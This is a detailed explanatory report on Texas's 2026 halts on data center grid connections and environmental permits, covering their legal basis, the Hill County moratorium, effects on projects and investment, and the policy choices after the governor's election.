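TCEQ suspended more stormwater permits than the groups had counted. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Law said the system had approved projects for OpenAI and Amazon on the Monday the groups published their findings and the next day. The agency may also have found other permits once it started looking.

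Law worried that contractors accustomed to automatic approval might not know about the suspension and would keep working. Once a crew has cleared and leveled a site, the state can stop further work but can't put the trees and topsoil back.

### TCEQ's defense

TCEQ denied violating the order, according to KWBU's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026). In an October 19 letter to Abbott, TCEQ's interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote that staff were screening pending applications and had paused those "subject to the directive." Foxhall quotes him as saying the pause covered construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers."

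Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, defended the agency on different grounds. He said that the order applied to approving permits, and that TCEQ had neither approved any nor taken any "proactive actions" toward approval. The distinction between approving and processing is a fair answer to the complaint about the 14 engineering steps. It would also let TCEQ finish its reviews during the freeze and issue permits soon afterward.

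It is hard to argue that the stormwater approvals fell outside the order. Perhaps no employee took a "proactive" step when STEERS approved a notice, but the developer still received permission to start grading. TCEQ also suspended these permits, and Sundeen (2026) reports in *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* that regulators described them as issued after the moratorium.

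The two defenses also don't match. Mahaleris said that staff could keep processing applications, while Schar said the agency had paused them. If Schar is right, the agency would need to explain why an engineer completed the review for Edged Energy's generators. Staff may have been deciding whether the freeze applied, but they could have done that without an engineering review.

Schar's phrase "directly supporting" also left unclear whether the freeze covered power plants that would serve both data centers and other customers. Industrial Info reports that NRG has proposed such a plant in Hood County, a 1,200 MW gas plant that would supply a nearby data center and the rest of the Texas grid. If TCEQ treated such plants as data center projects, the freeze would delay electricity for other customers too, but if it didn't, developers could escape the freeze by promising to sell some of their power.

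The argument over air permits remained unsettled after the STEERS shutdown. *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (Larned, 2026) found in late October that TCEQ had suspended all stormwater notices for data centers but appeared to be handling emissions certifications and pollution notices as before. So the agency had fixed the automatic approvals but had not clearly adopted the full pause on processing that Schar had described.

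This matters because the air permits involve far more pollution than stormwater approvals, which let developers start work sooner. An air permit allows emissions for as long as the plant runs. Baddour reported that the gas projects in the groups' records would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as a mid-sized industrialized country.

### What a Texas governor can order

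Abbott's two halts depended on cooperation from bodies he influenced but did not run. The Texas Constitution makes the governor the state's chief executive, responsible for seeing that its laws are faithfully executed. The governor can also demand written information from executive officers, which gives Abbott's requests for reports a firm basis. But the Legislature has assigned decisions about grid connections and environmental permits to other bodies.

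| Body | The governor's formal influence | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| PUCT | Appoints the commissioners, with Senate approval | The commissioners, by vote |
| ERCOT | Appoints one of the three people who select most of its board | ERCOT, under rules the PUCT approves |
| TCEQ | Appoints the three commissioners, with Senate approval | The commissioners, or the executive director they hire |

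A governor needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to remove a commissioner he appointed, even one who refuses an order. He also has informal power, because commissioners may want another term and agencies want his support for their budgets. He has much broader authority in a declared disaster, when he can suspend some state rules, but Abbott gave these orders in letters, not in a disaster declaration.

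A Texas court has ruled against a governor in a similar dispute. In 2005 Governor Rick Perry ordered the state to speed up permits for new power plants. Opponents of several proposed coal plants sued, and in February 2007 Stephen Yelenosky, a state district judge in Travis County, found that Perry lacked the authority to rush the hearings. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Perry was trying to speed permits up, not stop them. Still, a developer challenging Abbott could have made much the same argument, that the Legislature had given control of the process to someone else.

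The state's best reply is that Abbott didn't need the power to command the agencies if they could legally do what he asked on their own. Agencies have some discretion over the order and pace of their work. If TCEQ or the PUCT agreed with the governor's reasons for a delay, that agency's own statutes would determine whether the delay was legal.

By this test, the connection pause has the stronger basis, at least in part, because the PUCT had voted to excuse ERCOT from several Batch Zero deadlines. Developers affected by those delays would have to challenge a decision by the responsible regulator, not just a letter from Abbott. But the vote did not directly address ERCOT's decision to stop 17 finished projects from switching on, so the developers of those projects may have the best case against the pause.

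TCEQ's position was weaker. Schar justified pausing applications by saying they were "subject to the directive," which refers to Abbott's letter, not to any power under environmental law. A court might have accepted a short delay anyway, but it would have asked why the information Abbott sought was relevant to the permits.

### Deadlines and applicants' rights

Much of that information isn't relevant to an air permit. The Texas Clean Air Act tells TCEQ to grant a construction permit within a reasonable time if the applicant will use the best available pollution controls and the emissions won't endanger public health or property. A company's tax breaks and the traffic around its site aren't part of that test. TCEQ could consider water use when deciding on a water right, but it would have trouble refusing a data center an air permit for using too much water. TCEQ could therefore follow Abbott's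 instruction to use the audit in permit decisions in some cases, but probably not in others.

A "reasonable time" is vague, and eight weeks would be hard to call unreasonable for a large gas plant. For the biggest sources, the federal Clean Air Act requires a state that issues these permits to grant or deny each one within a year of receiving a complete application. The state could have held an application filed in August 2026 for the whole freeze without missing that deadline, but it might have missed the deadline for one filed the previous autumn.

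Applicants can also challenge inaction under the Texas Water Code. A person harmed by TCEQ's failure to act with reasonable promptness can ask a court to make the agency explain the delay, and the court can order it to act. This remedy would have become more useful if the freeze had lasted through the legislative session.

Developers whose stormwater permits TCEQ suspended had a different argument, based on the Texas Administrative Procedure Act. Under the Act, an agency generally can't suspend a permit until it has told the holder what facts justify the suspension and given it a chance to show that it is complying with the law. TCEQ acted within a day or two, and Law's concern that contractors might not know suggests that notice was hurried at best. The agency could respond that automatic approvals were provisional and that it was only completing its review. No court has considered that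 argument.

The same act requires agencies to publish most new rules and take public comment before adopting them. A developer could argue that a general halt on data center permits is a rule because it applies to a whole class of applicants. The state could respond that the halt is a temporary way of managing applications. The grid audit faced the same problem. Foley & Lardner warned in August that formal rulemaking could significantly delay the audit, and urged developers to push for a simpler process. Skipping the formal steps got developers an earlier answer but left the audit more exposed to a legal challenge.

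ERCOT's and the PUCT's own rules set most of the deadlines for grid connections, and the commission could grant exceptions. It has less freedom where the Legislature has set a deadline. Under Senate Bill 6, for example, the PUCT has 180 days to decide whether a large load can take power directly from an existing plant, and the arrangement counts as approved if the commission misses the deadline. Abbott couldn't extend that period by letter. The law also requires the commission to support business development while protecting reliability, so an indefinite halt would be harder to defend than one tied to a specific check.

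### Why the orders went unchallenged

No developer is known to have sued over either order, and no court has ruled on them. The permit freeze ended before a lawsuit would have gotten far. Developers also had reasons not to antagonize officials whose approval they still needed, and dozens had publicly endorsed Abbott's approach.

Developers would have had difficulty recovering damages. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects the state and its agencies from most claims for damages, and that many complaints against ERCOT must go to the PUCT first. A developer can still ask a court to stop an official who acts without legal authority, but winning would only return the application to the queue, not secure the permit or connection.

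Companies could try to limit their losses through their contracts. The law firm Troutman advised companies with projects tied to ERCOT's timetable to check what their agreements said about changes in the law, events beyond their control and termination. A developer could then ask a lender or customer for more time without proving that Abbott had exceeded his powers.

In KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026), some critics argue that Abbott had to call a special session to regulate data centers properly. Lawmakers could have given the agencies clear authority to pause approvals and set limits on water use or noise. They could also have refused, which would have been an awkward public defeat for Abbott weeks before the election.

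### Hill County's moratorium

Hill County, south of Fort Worth, tried to halt data centers with less legal authority and was sued almost immediately. In May its commissioners voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers, power plants and large battery projects in unincorporated areas. They wanted time to study the effects on water, electricity and emergency services, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*.

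RCM Hill, a developer planning a 1,235 MW data center near Hillsboro, sued in federal court. The company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project. It had also signed contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It claimed that the moratorium had disrupted talks with investors and possible tenants.

Much of RCM Hill's case came from county officials themselves. Texas counties have only the powers that state law grants them, and the county attorney, David Holmes, had warned before the vote that these might not include the power to impose a moratorium. The lawsuit quotes the county judge, who heads the commissioners court, as calling the proposal "illegal" at the same meeting. In June the commissioners voted unanimously to withdraw the moratorium, saying they wanted to protect taxpayers from the cost of losing the lawsuit.

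Hood County's commissioners faced the same obstacle. Industrial Info reported that after an eight-hour meeting, a county attorney cited a letter from a state lawmaker and told them they couldn't impose a moratorium.

The legal doubts about Abbott's orders are narrower. Nobody disputes that Texas can require an air permit or refuse an unsafe grid connection, whereas Hill County had no comparable approval to withhold. At the state level, it is unclear who can order a delay, for what reasons and for how long. Counties are also easier to sue for money because they don't share the state's immunity from damages in federal court, so defending a moratorium could have cost Hill County much more than TCEQ.

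After withdrawing the moratorium, Hill County adopted a review process that resembles part of Abbott's audit. Developers must tell the county about a project's expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents. The county can use this information to negotiate or to warn the public, but the review doesn't give it the power to refuse a project.

RCM Hill continued its lawsuit after the repeal, claiming that the moratorium had harmed the company from the moment the county adopted it. It argued, among other things, that the county had endangered the company's eligibility for Batch Zero, which could delay the data center by a year or more. Within weeks, Abbott's August order delayed Batch Zero for every developer in it.

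## What the halts did to projects and investment

Analysts began estimating the effects of the connection pause within two days of Abbott's August order. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, calculated that the pause put about 20% of planned US data center capacity at risk of delay, Utility Dive reported. The effects visible by early December were much smaller. Some finished data centers could not switch on, and many developers had to wait longer to learn how much power they would get, but there was little sign of companies leaving Texas.

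### BloombergNEF's forecast

BloombergNEF was tracking almost 49.8 GW of affected projects in Texas. If that is 20% of the national pipeline, developers were planning about 250 GW across the country. US data center demand in 2025 was almost 50 GW, according to Utility Dive's account of an earlier BloombergNEF report.

A pipeline of that size contains many projects that won't open soon, if at all. More than 70% of the Texas capacity was at an early stage, which leaves less than 15 GW further along. A BloombergNEF analyst had warned that more than 70 projects of gigawatt scale were skewing the national total. The firm expected Texas to add about 8.25 GW through 2030, a sixth of the capacity it described as at risk. BloombergNEF said it might raise that forecast significantly if Batch Zero went ahead as planned, and in 2025 Texas had exceeded the firm's expectations by more than any other region.

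BloombergNEF also estimated that data centers could lose $8 billion in revenue by the first quarter of 2027. It gave three assumptions:

- Texas would add about 1.2 GW of data center capacity between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.
- AI would account for 60% of the delayed capacity, or 0.72 GW if the pause delayed all of it.
- AI computing capacity can earn about $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month, so 0.72 GW would earn about $1.27 billion a month.

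At that rate, $8 billion is a little over six months of revenue from all the AI capacity due in the period. That figure is close to a worst case, because the data centers would have opened one by one, some of them before August 3. If the openings had been spread evenly over the 12 months, the pause would have deferred about $0.9 billion in AI revenue by December 6, and would defer about $3.4 billion if it lasted through March.

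Even those amounts may be too high, because data centers that are already connected can keep adding computers without a new approval. In July, the approved large loads were drawing about 5 GW less than ERCOT had cleared them to use, so some of the growth BloombergNEF expected could continue during the pause.

POWER Magazine's *Batch Zero* puts the cost to projects at up to $15 billion, based on the same BloombergNEF analysis. Treating all the delayed capacity as AI would raise the $8 billion estimate to only about $13 billion, so the $15 billion figure is probably also based on a longer delay or more affected capacity.

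Lost revenue also overstates the economic damage. A data center that opens four months late can still earn money for years, although its chips will be four months older when it starts. During the delay, its owner doesn't pay to run the computers, and some customers will rent capacity elsewhere, so other companies earn that revenue.

The US Energy Information Administration lowered a forecast on August 11 because of what it called "a pause on new data center development," according to Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build*. The agency's wording was broader than Abbott's order, which stopped new grid connections but let some construction continue. In *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, Gaus (2026) predicted on August 25 that the audit would cool the construction market. President Donald Trump called Abbott's change of course an economic "mistake,"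 according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic*. BloombergNEF kept its 20% figure in *States Put Data Centers on Pause*, a podcast that also covers New York and Pennsylvania, and warned that even short delays could cost developers billions.

### How much time developers lost

The connection pause did the most immediate harm to projects that were ready first. A data center that could have switched on on August 3 had lost just over four months by December 6 and will have lost four and a half by December 17, when the PUCT discusses the audit. ERCOT counted 17 finished projects that the pause would affect through the end of 2026. Any due to start in late autumn had lost only a few weeks.

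Another 23 projects due to start in the first half of 2027 may not be delayed. The PUCT's August decision let ERCOT keep them in its stability assessments, and Pillsbury told clients that ERCOT could continue processing projects during the audit. To start on time, the 23 projects still have to pass those assessments, and ERCOT has to resume approving connections before their planned start dates.

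Most of the other projects in Batch Zero would have waited until 2027 for an answer even without the halts. ERCOT had planned to classify them on August 7 and announce their allotments on April 9, 2027. If it makes the classifications final on December 17, that step will be 132 days late. An equal delay to the allotments would move them to around August 19, 2027.

Counting instead from August 31, the latest date ERCOT had allowed for settling the list of projects, the delay is 108 days and allotments would come around July 26. So the pause probably delayed these developers by about four months. ERCOT might recover some of that time, but a new law in 2027 could add to the delay.

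A four-month delay would also push back later steps. Under the plan in ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), developers had until June 2027 to prove that they controlled their land and post financial security for the project. That deadline would move to October 2027. A developer that waits for its allotment before starting 18 to 24 months of construction could now open between February and August 2029, rather than between October 2028 and April 2029. A developer planning to open in 2030 may still be able to open on schedule.

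The permit freeze was shorter. Abbott ordered it on September 21, and his office ended it with a notice to TCEQ on November 13. By November 16, eight weeks after the order, the agency had returned to normal review. The freeze therefore directly delayed permits by at most eight weeks, and the typical delay depends on what TCEQ's staff did during that time.

How long the freeze delayed a permit depends on whether TCEQ staff kept reviewing applications during it. Abbott's press secretary said they did, in which case a permit due on October 19 was four weeks late and one due in December was not late. The agency's interim director said they stopped, in which case any pending application could have lost the full eight weeks. TCEQ had approved a major permit for SpaceX by November 19, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). An approval that soon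 after the freeze suggests that staff had already done most of the work on that application.

| Project | What it was waiting for | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finished data center of 75 MW or more | ERCOT's permission to switch on | Up to 4 months by December 6 |
| Base load due to start in early 2027 | Stability assessment and final classification | None, if it passes and approvals resume in time |
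| Studied load in Batch Zero | Its power allotment | About 4 months |
| Data center of 25 MW to just under 75 MW | Its utility's permission to connect | None from the connection pause |
| Any site that needs a TCEQ permit | An air or stormwater permit | Up to 8 weeks |

The halts overlapped, so developers that needed both approvals did not necessarily face the sum of the two delays. A site that won't receive its grid allotment until the summer of 2027 could probably wait eight weeks for an air permit without opening any later. The permit freeze mattered more to a self-powered data center that was ready to build, since it had no grid connection to wait for.

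### Withdrawals and financing

By December 6, nobody had published a count of projects that had withdrawn or moved to another state. The best evidence that some developers considered doing so comes from Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, whom Webb quoted in an article published the morning after the August order. One of Lill's clients had asked whether a project that dropped out of Batch Zero that week could still recover its payment of $50,000 per megawatt. Lill said smaller developers couldn't afford to keep their financing in place while they waited for the audit.

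Lill's explanation is plausible, although the client's question doesn't show that the project withdrew. A developer that has borrowed $100 million at 10% interest owes about $3.8 million in interest for a delay of four and a half months. A large technology company can pay that from its other business, but a small developer may have no income until the data center opens, and its lender may not agree to wait.

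Arushi Sharma Frank of the investment firm Luminary Strategies said larger companies were more worried about what the Legislature would do. She told Webb that projects qualifying for Batch Zero were already well financed and might be able to survive the pause. As an investor, she preferred a special session to waiting until February for lawmakers to act. WilmerHale's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks for Data Center Developers* (2026) treats the audit as a sign that large projects in Texas face a greater risk of delay from new oversight.

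By late August, lawyers at Bracewell (2026) were describing developers and investors as "recalibrating, rather than retreating." Bryan Clark, one of the firm's lawyers, said the main question was how quickly projects could advance, not whether companies still wanted to build in Texas. His colleague Jared Berg was more cautious, saying some developers and financial partners were considering whether to keep their commitments or put the money elsewhere.

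These accounts are useful because the lawyers talk to developers, but they are biased toward companies that stayed in Texas, since those that gave up on the state have less need of a Texas energy lawyer. Berg was also describing decisions that investors had not yet made. His remarks show that the uncertainty had reached lenders and investors, but not that they had charged developers more or withdrawn money.

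Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara were among the companies that publicly agreed to Abbott's standards within a week of the order, Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. The law firm Holland & Knight then set up a trade association to represent data centers before Texas lawmakers, according to Warner and Thornton, two of its lawyers. Endorsing the standards costs much less than building a data center, but companies that planned to leave Texas would have had little reason to endorse them.

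The power company NRG was still close to a 1.2 GW agreement with a hyperscaler in the week of the order, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *NRG Nears 1.2-GW Hyperscaler Deal Amid Texas Data Center Pause*. It was unclear whether the audit would affect the agreement.

According to an article in News From The States, other industries seeking a grid connection also no longer knew when, or whether, they would get one. Factories in Batch Zero faced the same delay to their allotments as data centers did.

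### Missed deadlines in contracts

Many developers had written ERCOT's schedule into their contracts. For example, a lender may release a loan in stages as a project reaches agreed milestones. Troutman Pepper Locke advised clients to review any loan payments or land purchases they had timed around August 7, when ERCOT was supposed to classify the projects.

Suppose a developer had an option to buy a site by August 31 and planned to buy only if ERCOT accepted the project for Batch Zero. ERCOT didn't send even provisional classifications until September 3, so the developer would have had to pay for an extension, buy the land without knowing whether it would get power, or give up the site.

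Whether a developer can get out of such a commitment depends on the contract. Many agreements have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. The pause made buying land or paying rent less attractive but didn't prevent anyone from doing so. Seyfarth, another law firm, warned that a delay at ERCOT would not necessarily excuse a party from its obligations under a lease, purchase agreement or loan. A developer would have a stronger case if its contract had a clause specifically about delays in getting power.

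The firms warned clients about possible disputes but didn't report any that had begun. Companies often settle such problems privately by extending a deadline for a fee, so the delay may have cost money even though there are no known lawsuits.

### Companies that gained from the pause

Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein argued that the audit could raise the value of bitcoin mining and AI sites that already had approved power, according to The Block's *Bernstein says Texas data center audit could boost value*. A company with an approved site can offer computing capacity while its competitors wait for connections, and may be able to charge more for it.

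Bernstein said the audit did not affect the contracts that the miners it covered were carrying out, because all of them were for approved capacity. It expected Riot Platforms and IREN to benefit from their large approved sites in Texas, and TeraWulf from having sites in other states. It considered Cipher Digital, CleanSpark and Core Scientific more exposed because their next expansions depended on Texas connections. These were forecasts of how the order would affect the companies' value.

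Developers still in the queue could also gain. Pillsbury expected well-funded projects to benefit if the audit removed speculative ones. A four-month delay might be worthwhile for a Batch Zero developer if enough rivals dropped out that the developer received 400 MW instead of 200 MW. Developers won't know whether they have gained this way until ERCOT announces the allotments.

### The industry's case for the audit

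The Data Center Coalition presented the audit as a chance to separate responsible developers from bad actors. Its policy chief, Dan Diorio, also wanted regulators to distinguish speculative projects from "serious, committed investors and community partners," Utility Dive reported. He urged the PUCT and ERCOT to move quickly to avoid delaying good projects unnecessarily.

The audit is better suited to finding speculative projects than irresponsible ones, because a project can fail only the eligibility check. According to Warner and Thornton, state regulators conceded to a House committee on August 19 that they had no explicit authority over the community questions and would rely on developers' voluntary statements.

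Enverus agreed that speculative projects were most at risk, and argued that the audit would not slow down well-funded developers. It was probably right that those developers would pass the audit, but wrong about the delay, because ERCOT stopped every large data center from switching on, regardless of its owner's funding. The 17 finished projects lost the most time even though they had the strongest evidence that they were real, while an early-stage project with no customer and a planned 2030 opening lost very little.

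ERCOT could have reduced this problem by checking the finished projects first and letting each one switch on as soon as it passed. Instead, they all had to wait until the entire eligibility check was finished. For the developers with the best claim to be serious, the audit therefore did not meet Diorio's condition that it avoid unnecessary delay.

### Public Citizen's "Band-Aid"

Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, called the August order "another Band-Aid." He told Webb that Abbott had welcomed companies first and put off protecting residents until many data centers were already running or on their way.

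Much of what followed supports Shelley's view. Neither halt reduced pollution or water use at data centers that were already open. When TCEQ resumed reviewing permits in November, it said it would evaluate applications under existing state and federal laws, The Gilmer Mirror reported. A developer whose air permit application met the legal standard in September could therefore expect approval in November without changing the project.

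But Shelley was speaking before ERCOT had collected any answers. The 93% response rate was an improvement on the state's earlier surveys, and the eligibility check could lead ERCOT to remove projects that would otherwise take up grid capacity. Gleeson, the PUCT's chairman, told developers that the results would shape legislation in 2027, according to Warner and Thornton. Shelley was right about the halts themselves, which postponed decisions without changing the standards for making them. But the audit may be more useful than he expected if lawmakers act on it.

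### Bills, water and reliability

Four months after the August order, there was no evidence that either halt had lowered household electric bills. The PUCT's proposed minimum charge for large loads could lower them, but the commission started work on it before the pause and could have finished it without one. Under the current method, transmission charges for 2027 depend on demand at four peaks between June and September 2026. The pause began after the first two peaks, and keeping data centers off the grid for the other two would, if anything, slightly raise other customers' share of the cost.

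Any benefit to reliability in 2026 was also small. The 17 finished projects would draw 6.6 GW after five years. If they grew at an even pace, they would add about 1.3 GW in the first year, or 1.4% of the record peak. The grid met that peak in July without an emergency. Delaying new demand leaves more spare power for the winter, but nobody has shown that Texas needed the extra margin.

The audit could help reliability later if it keeps the Batch Zero study free of projects that nobody will build. The size of that benefit depends on how many projects fail the audit, a number ERCOT plans to report on December 10. But the pause also delayed the load forecast and reliability assessment that Texas uses to prepare for new demand.

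In the short term, the halts saved only the water that the delayed data centers would have used in the meantime. Neither order limited how much water they could use once they open. ERCOT's survey could still help planners if ERCOT publishes the answers by location, since a town could learn very little about its own supply from a single statewide total.

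## Ending the permit freeze and choosing what replaces it

Abbott's office lifted the permit freeze ten days after he lost the election but left the connection pause in place. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to halt approvals again after she takes office on January 19, 2027. Developers therefore have about two months in which TCEQ will decide on permits under its pre-freeze standards.

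### Abbott's campaign and the polls

Abbott had helped bring the industry to Texas. He signed the 2015 law that created the sales tax exemption for large data centers, and he made his "epicenter" remark at an event where Google announced a $40 billion investment in the state (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Martinez (2026) called his June 2026 proposals a striking departure for a state that prided itself on welcoming business, in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*. On June 30, at a campaign stop in Bullard, in East Texas, he went further and called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods.

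Much of the opposition came from rural communities, where Abbott needed a large margin. His lead also shrank over the year, though polls taken in the same week could differ by several points.

| Poll dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sample | Abbott | Hinojosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2–16 | University of Texas | 1,300 registered voters | 45% | 35% |
| June 19–27 | New York Times/Siena | 656 likely voters | 51% | 44% |
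| July 27–30 | Texas Southern University | 1,200 likely voters | 49% | 43% |
| July 27–30 | Texas A&M/ReconMR/Siena | 619 likely voters | 46% | 45% |
| September 15–19 | Texas Southern University | 1,800 likely voters | 49% | 45% |
| September 17–20 | Marist University | 1,139 registered voters | 46% | 49% |
| October 21–25 | Texas Southern University | 2,000 likely voters | 50% | 47% |
| October 27–November 1 | New York Times/Siena | 1,215 likely voters | 47% | 48% |

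Abbott issued both halts within days of polls that showed a close race. That makes an electoral motive plausible, but he had begun to turn against the industry in early June, when he still led by about seven points. The halts don't seem to have won him many votes. He led by six points in Texas Southern polling just before the August order, four just before the September order and three in late October. Those changes could be sampling error, and nobody can tell how he would have done without the halts.

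On November 3 Hinojosa won 52.8% of the vote to Abbott's 45.7%, a margin of about 707,000 votes. The final polling averages had Abbott ahead by about two points. Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026) reported that Hinojosa is the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990.

Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot, so the result should not be read as a referendum on data centers. Their candidate for lieutenant governor, Vikki Goodwin, won by six points, only one less than Hinojosa. Abbott still beat Hinojosa by about 30 points among rural voters in CNN's exit poll. The issue may have hurt Republicans in general, since 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that figure doesn't show which party those voters chose.

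### Lifting the freeze before the review ended

On October 23, after news that TCEQ's filing system had kept approving stormwater permits during Abbott's moratorium, Hinojosa (2026) accused him of "still approving data centers" despite an "election year 'pause.'" She had predicted that he would lift the moratorium on November 4, the day after the election. Abbott's office sent its notice nine days later than that, on Friday, November 13, and TCEQ resumed permitting the following Monday without telling the public, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026).

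In his September letter, Abbott had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review," The Gilmer Mirror reported. ERCOT had not completed its review in the ordinary sense of the words. It had collected survey answers from most of the projects, but it was still preparing its findings for December 10 and had not finished checking which projects belonged in Batch Zero.

Abbott had also said that TCEQ would issue no permits until the Texas Water Development Board finished its own review. The November notice concerned information that grid officials had gathered, so it didn't show that the water board had finished its review.

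The best defense of the decision relies on another sentence in the letter, where Abbott told other state agencies to wait until officials had the information they wanted. If that test also applied to TCEQ, a 93% response rate comes close to meeting it for the grid survey. Abbott had also set the condition himself, in a letter, so he was free to drop it, though he could have announced the change and explained why.

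The timing is harder to reconcile with Abbott's stated purpose. He had told TCEQ to use the audit's information in its permit decisions, which it could hardly do before ERCOT had analyzed the answers. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen complained that TCEQ had neither shared the results with communities nor explained how it would use them, and her group called on the commissioners to resign. In its statement, TCEQ mentioned only existing laws and regulations.

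It is impossible to tell whether Abbott lifted the freeze because he had lost. ERCOT updated regulators on the survey on November 5, which would have given him the same reason to lift it if he had won. Hinojosa had predicted that he would lift it whatever the result.

### The SpaceX permit and the applications behind it

One of TCEQ's first approvals after the freeze was an air permit for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. It covers a gas plant for a proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, the company's base near Brownsville. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 MW, Mesa reported, citing Politico. Together, the large loads that ERCOT has approved drew about six times that much at their peaks in July.

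*Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the turbines are mobile units and that SpaceX plans to replace them with eight permanent ones. Thomas works for Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Cleanview's analysis of satellite images indicated that SpaceX had begun installing the mobile turbines before it had the permit.

SpaceX proposed in its application to cap the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, at 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). Companies that stay below such a threshold usually avoid a more demanding review. This is legal, but the margin is so small that SpaceX will have to monitor the 35 turbines closely to stay within the limit.

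Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database every day, found no new permits for gas plants serving data centers for almost two months, then 2.9 GW of approvals in a few days. This helps answer a question that the October dispute left open. TCEQ seems to have withheld the permits that mattered most, whatever its staff did with pending applications.

Cleanview found 38 more pending applications and estimated that TCEQ could approve another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office. It counted 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers that already have permits, more than a quarter of the capacity of all gas plants operating in Texas. Only about 3 GW of that is running or under construction, so a permit is weak evidence that a plant will open soon.

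Some developers have started building with permits for only part of the power they need. In Shackelford County, Vantage is putting up all ten buildings of a campus for OpenAI. The company building the campus's power plant has a permit for 709 MW, less than half of what the campus requires, and wants to replace it with one for 2.6 GW. Before the freeze, TCEQ expected to decide on the larger permit by December 15.

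South of Dallas, Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for the AI company Anthropic, backed by a $15 billion loan. The campus will have no grid connection, and its current permit covers about 490 MW of the planned 1.6 GW. Thomas saw no way for TCEQ to issue the second permit in time. A new halt in January could leave Nexus with a partly powered campus and a very large debt, while SpaceX, which already has its permit, could continue.

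Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected this "lame-duck-permitting push" to make Democrats demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa, which would make an early deal between her and developers less likely. If they are right, the permits that a few developers got in November may hurt developers as a group.

### What Hinojosa can order in January

Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals until lawmakers pass what she calls "real protections," Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, reported. She told a television station before the election that it would apply to "any new permits." She wants new laws to:

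- make developers hire licensed union labor
- bar nondisclosure agreements
- make developers prove that households won't pay more for power or water
- end subsidies for data centers
- give communities a say in where data centers go

Since winning, she has tried to reassure business. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN, adding that she hated how they were taking advantage of Texas. The Data Center Coalition responded that its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

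On her first day, Hinojosa can withdraw or replace Abbott's directives and choose new chairs for the PUCT and TCEQ, but only from the commissioners Abbott appointed. She can name new commissioners only as seats open, and the Senate must confirm each one by a two-thirds vote. Republicans hold 19 of the 31 Senate seats, so she needs votes from at least nine of them if every senator is present.

| Measure | Who has to act | When it could start |
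|---|---|---|
| New halt on permits or grid connections | The governor, if the agencies cooperate | January 19, 2027 |
| Minimum transmission bill for large loads | The PUCT | After the final rule, expected in December 2026 |
| Repeal of the sales tax exemption | The Legislature | September 1, 2027, in most cases |
| County power to refuse a data center | The Legislature | September 1, 2027, in most cases |
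| Limits on nondisclosure agreements | The Legislature | September 1, 2027, in most cases |

A new halt would have the same legal weakness as Abbott's, because Hinojosa would also be asking agencies to withhold approvals that the Legislature told them to decide on. It would probably also last longer. A halt from January 19 to September 1 would last 225 days, about four times as long as the permit freeze, which would give a developer with a finished application more time and more reason to sue.

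A halt also wouldn't undo permits that TCEQ approves before January 19. The agency could revoke SpaceX's permit only on grounds in environmental law, which don't include a change of governor. Abbott could also let connection approvals resume before he leaves office. The PUCT is due to discuss the audit on December 17, and if he acted then, the 17 finished data centers would have 33 days to switch on before Hinojosa could stop them.

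During the campaign, Hinojosa also called for a special session, but the regular session opens on January 12, a week before she takes office. Her power to declare an emergency item will be more useful, because the Texas Constitution generally keeps lawmakers from passing anything but emergency items in the first 60 days of a session.

### Bills already filed

Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day allowed (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). The next day Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, announced a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption, calling the loss of revenue "unsustainable" (KXXV, 2026, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*).

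The exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). Texas has also done little to check that companies meet its requirements. *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026) reported that by July the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified and found six of them out of compliance. That is a high failure rate, although the state may have audited doubtful cases first.

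Huffman's bill has the support of 23 senators, more than the 21 votes a bill needs in the Senate to take effect immediately instead of in September. At least 11 of the backers are Republicans, since the Senate has only 12 Democrats. Immediate effect is harder to get in the House, where it requires 100 of the 150 members and Democrats will hold 83 or 84 seats. The revenue from the repeal will depend on whether it applies to data centers that already have the exemption or only to new ones.

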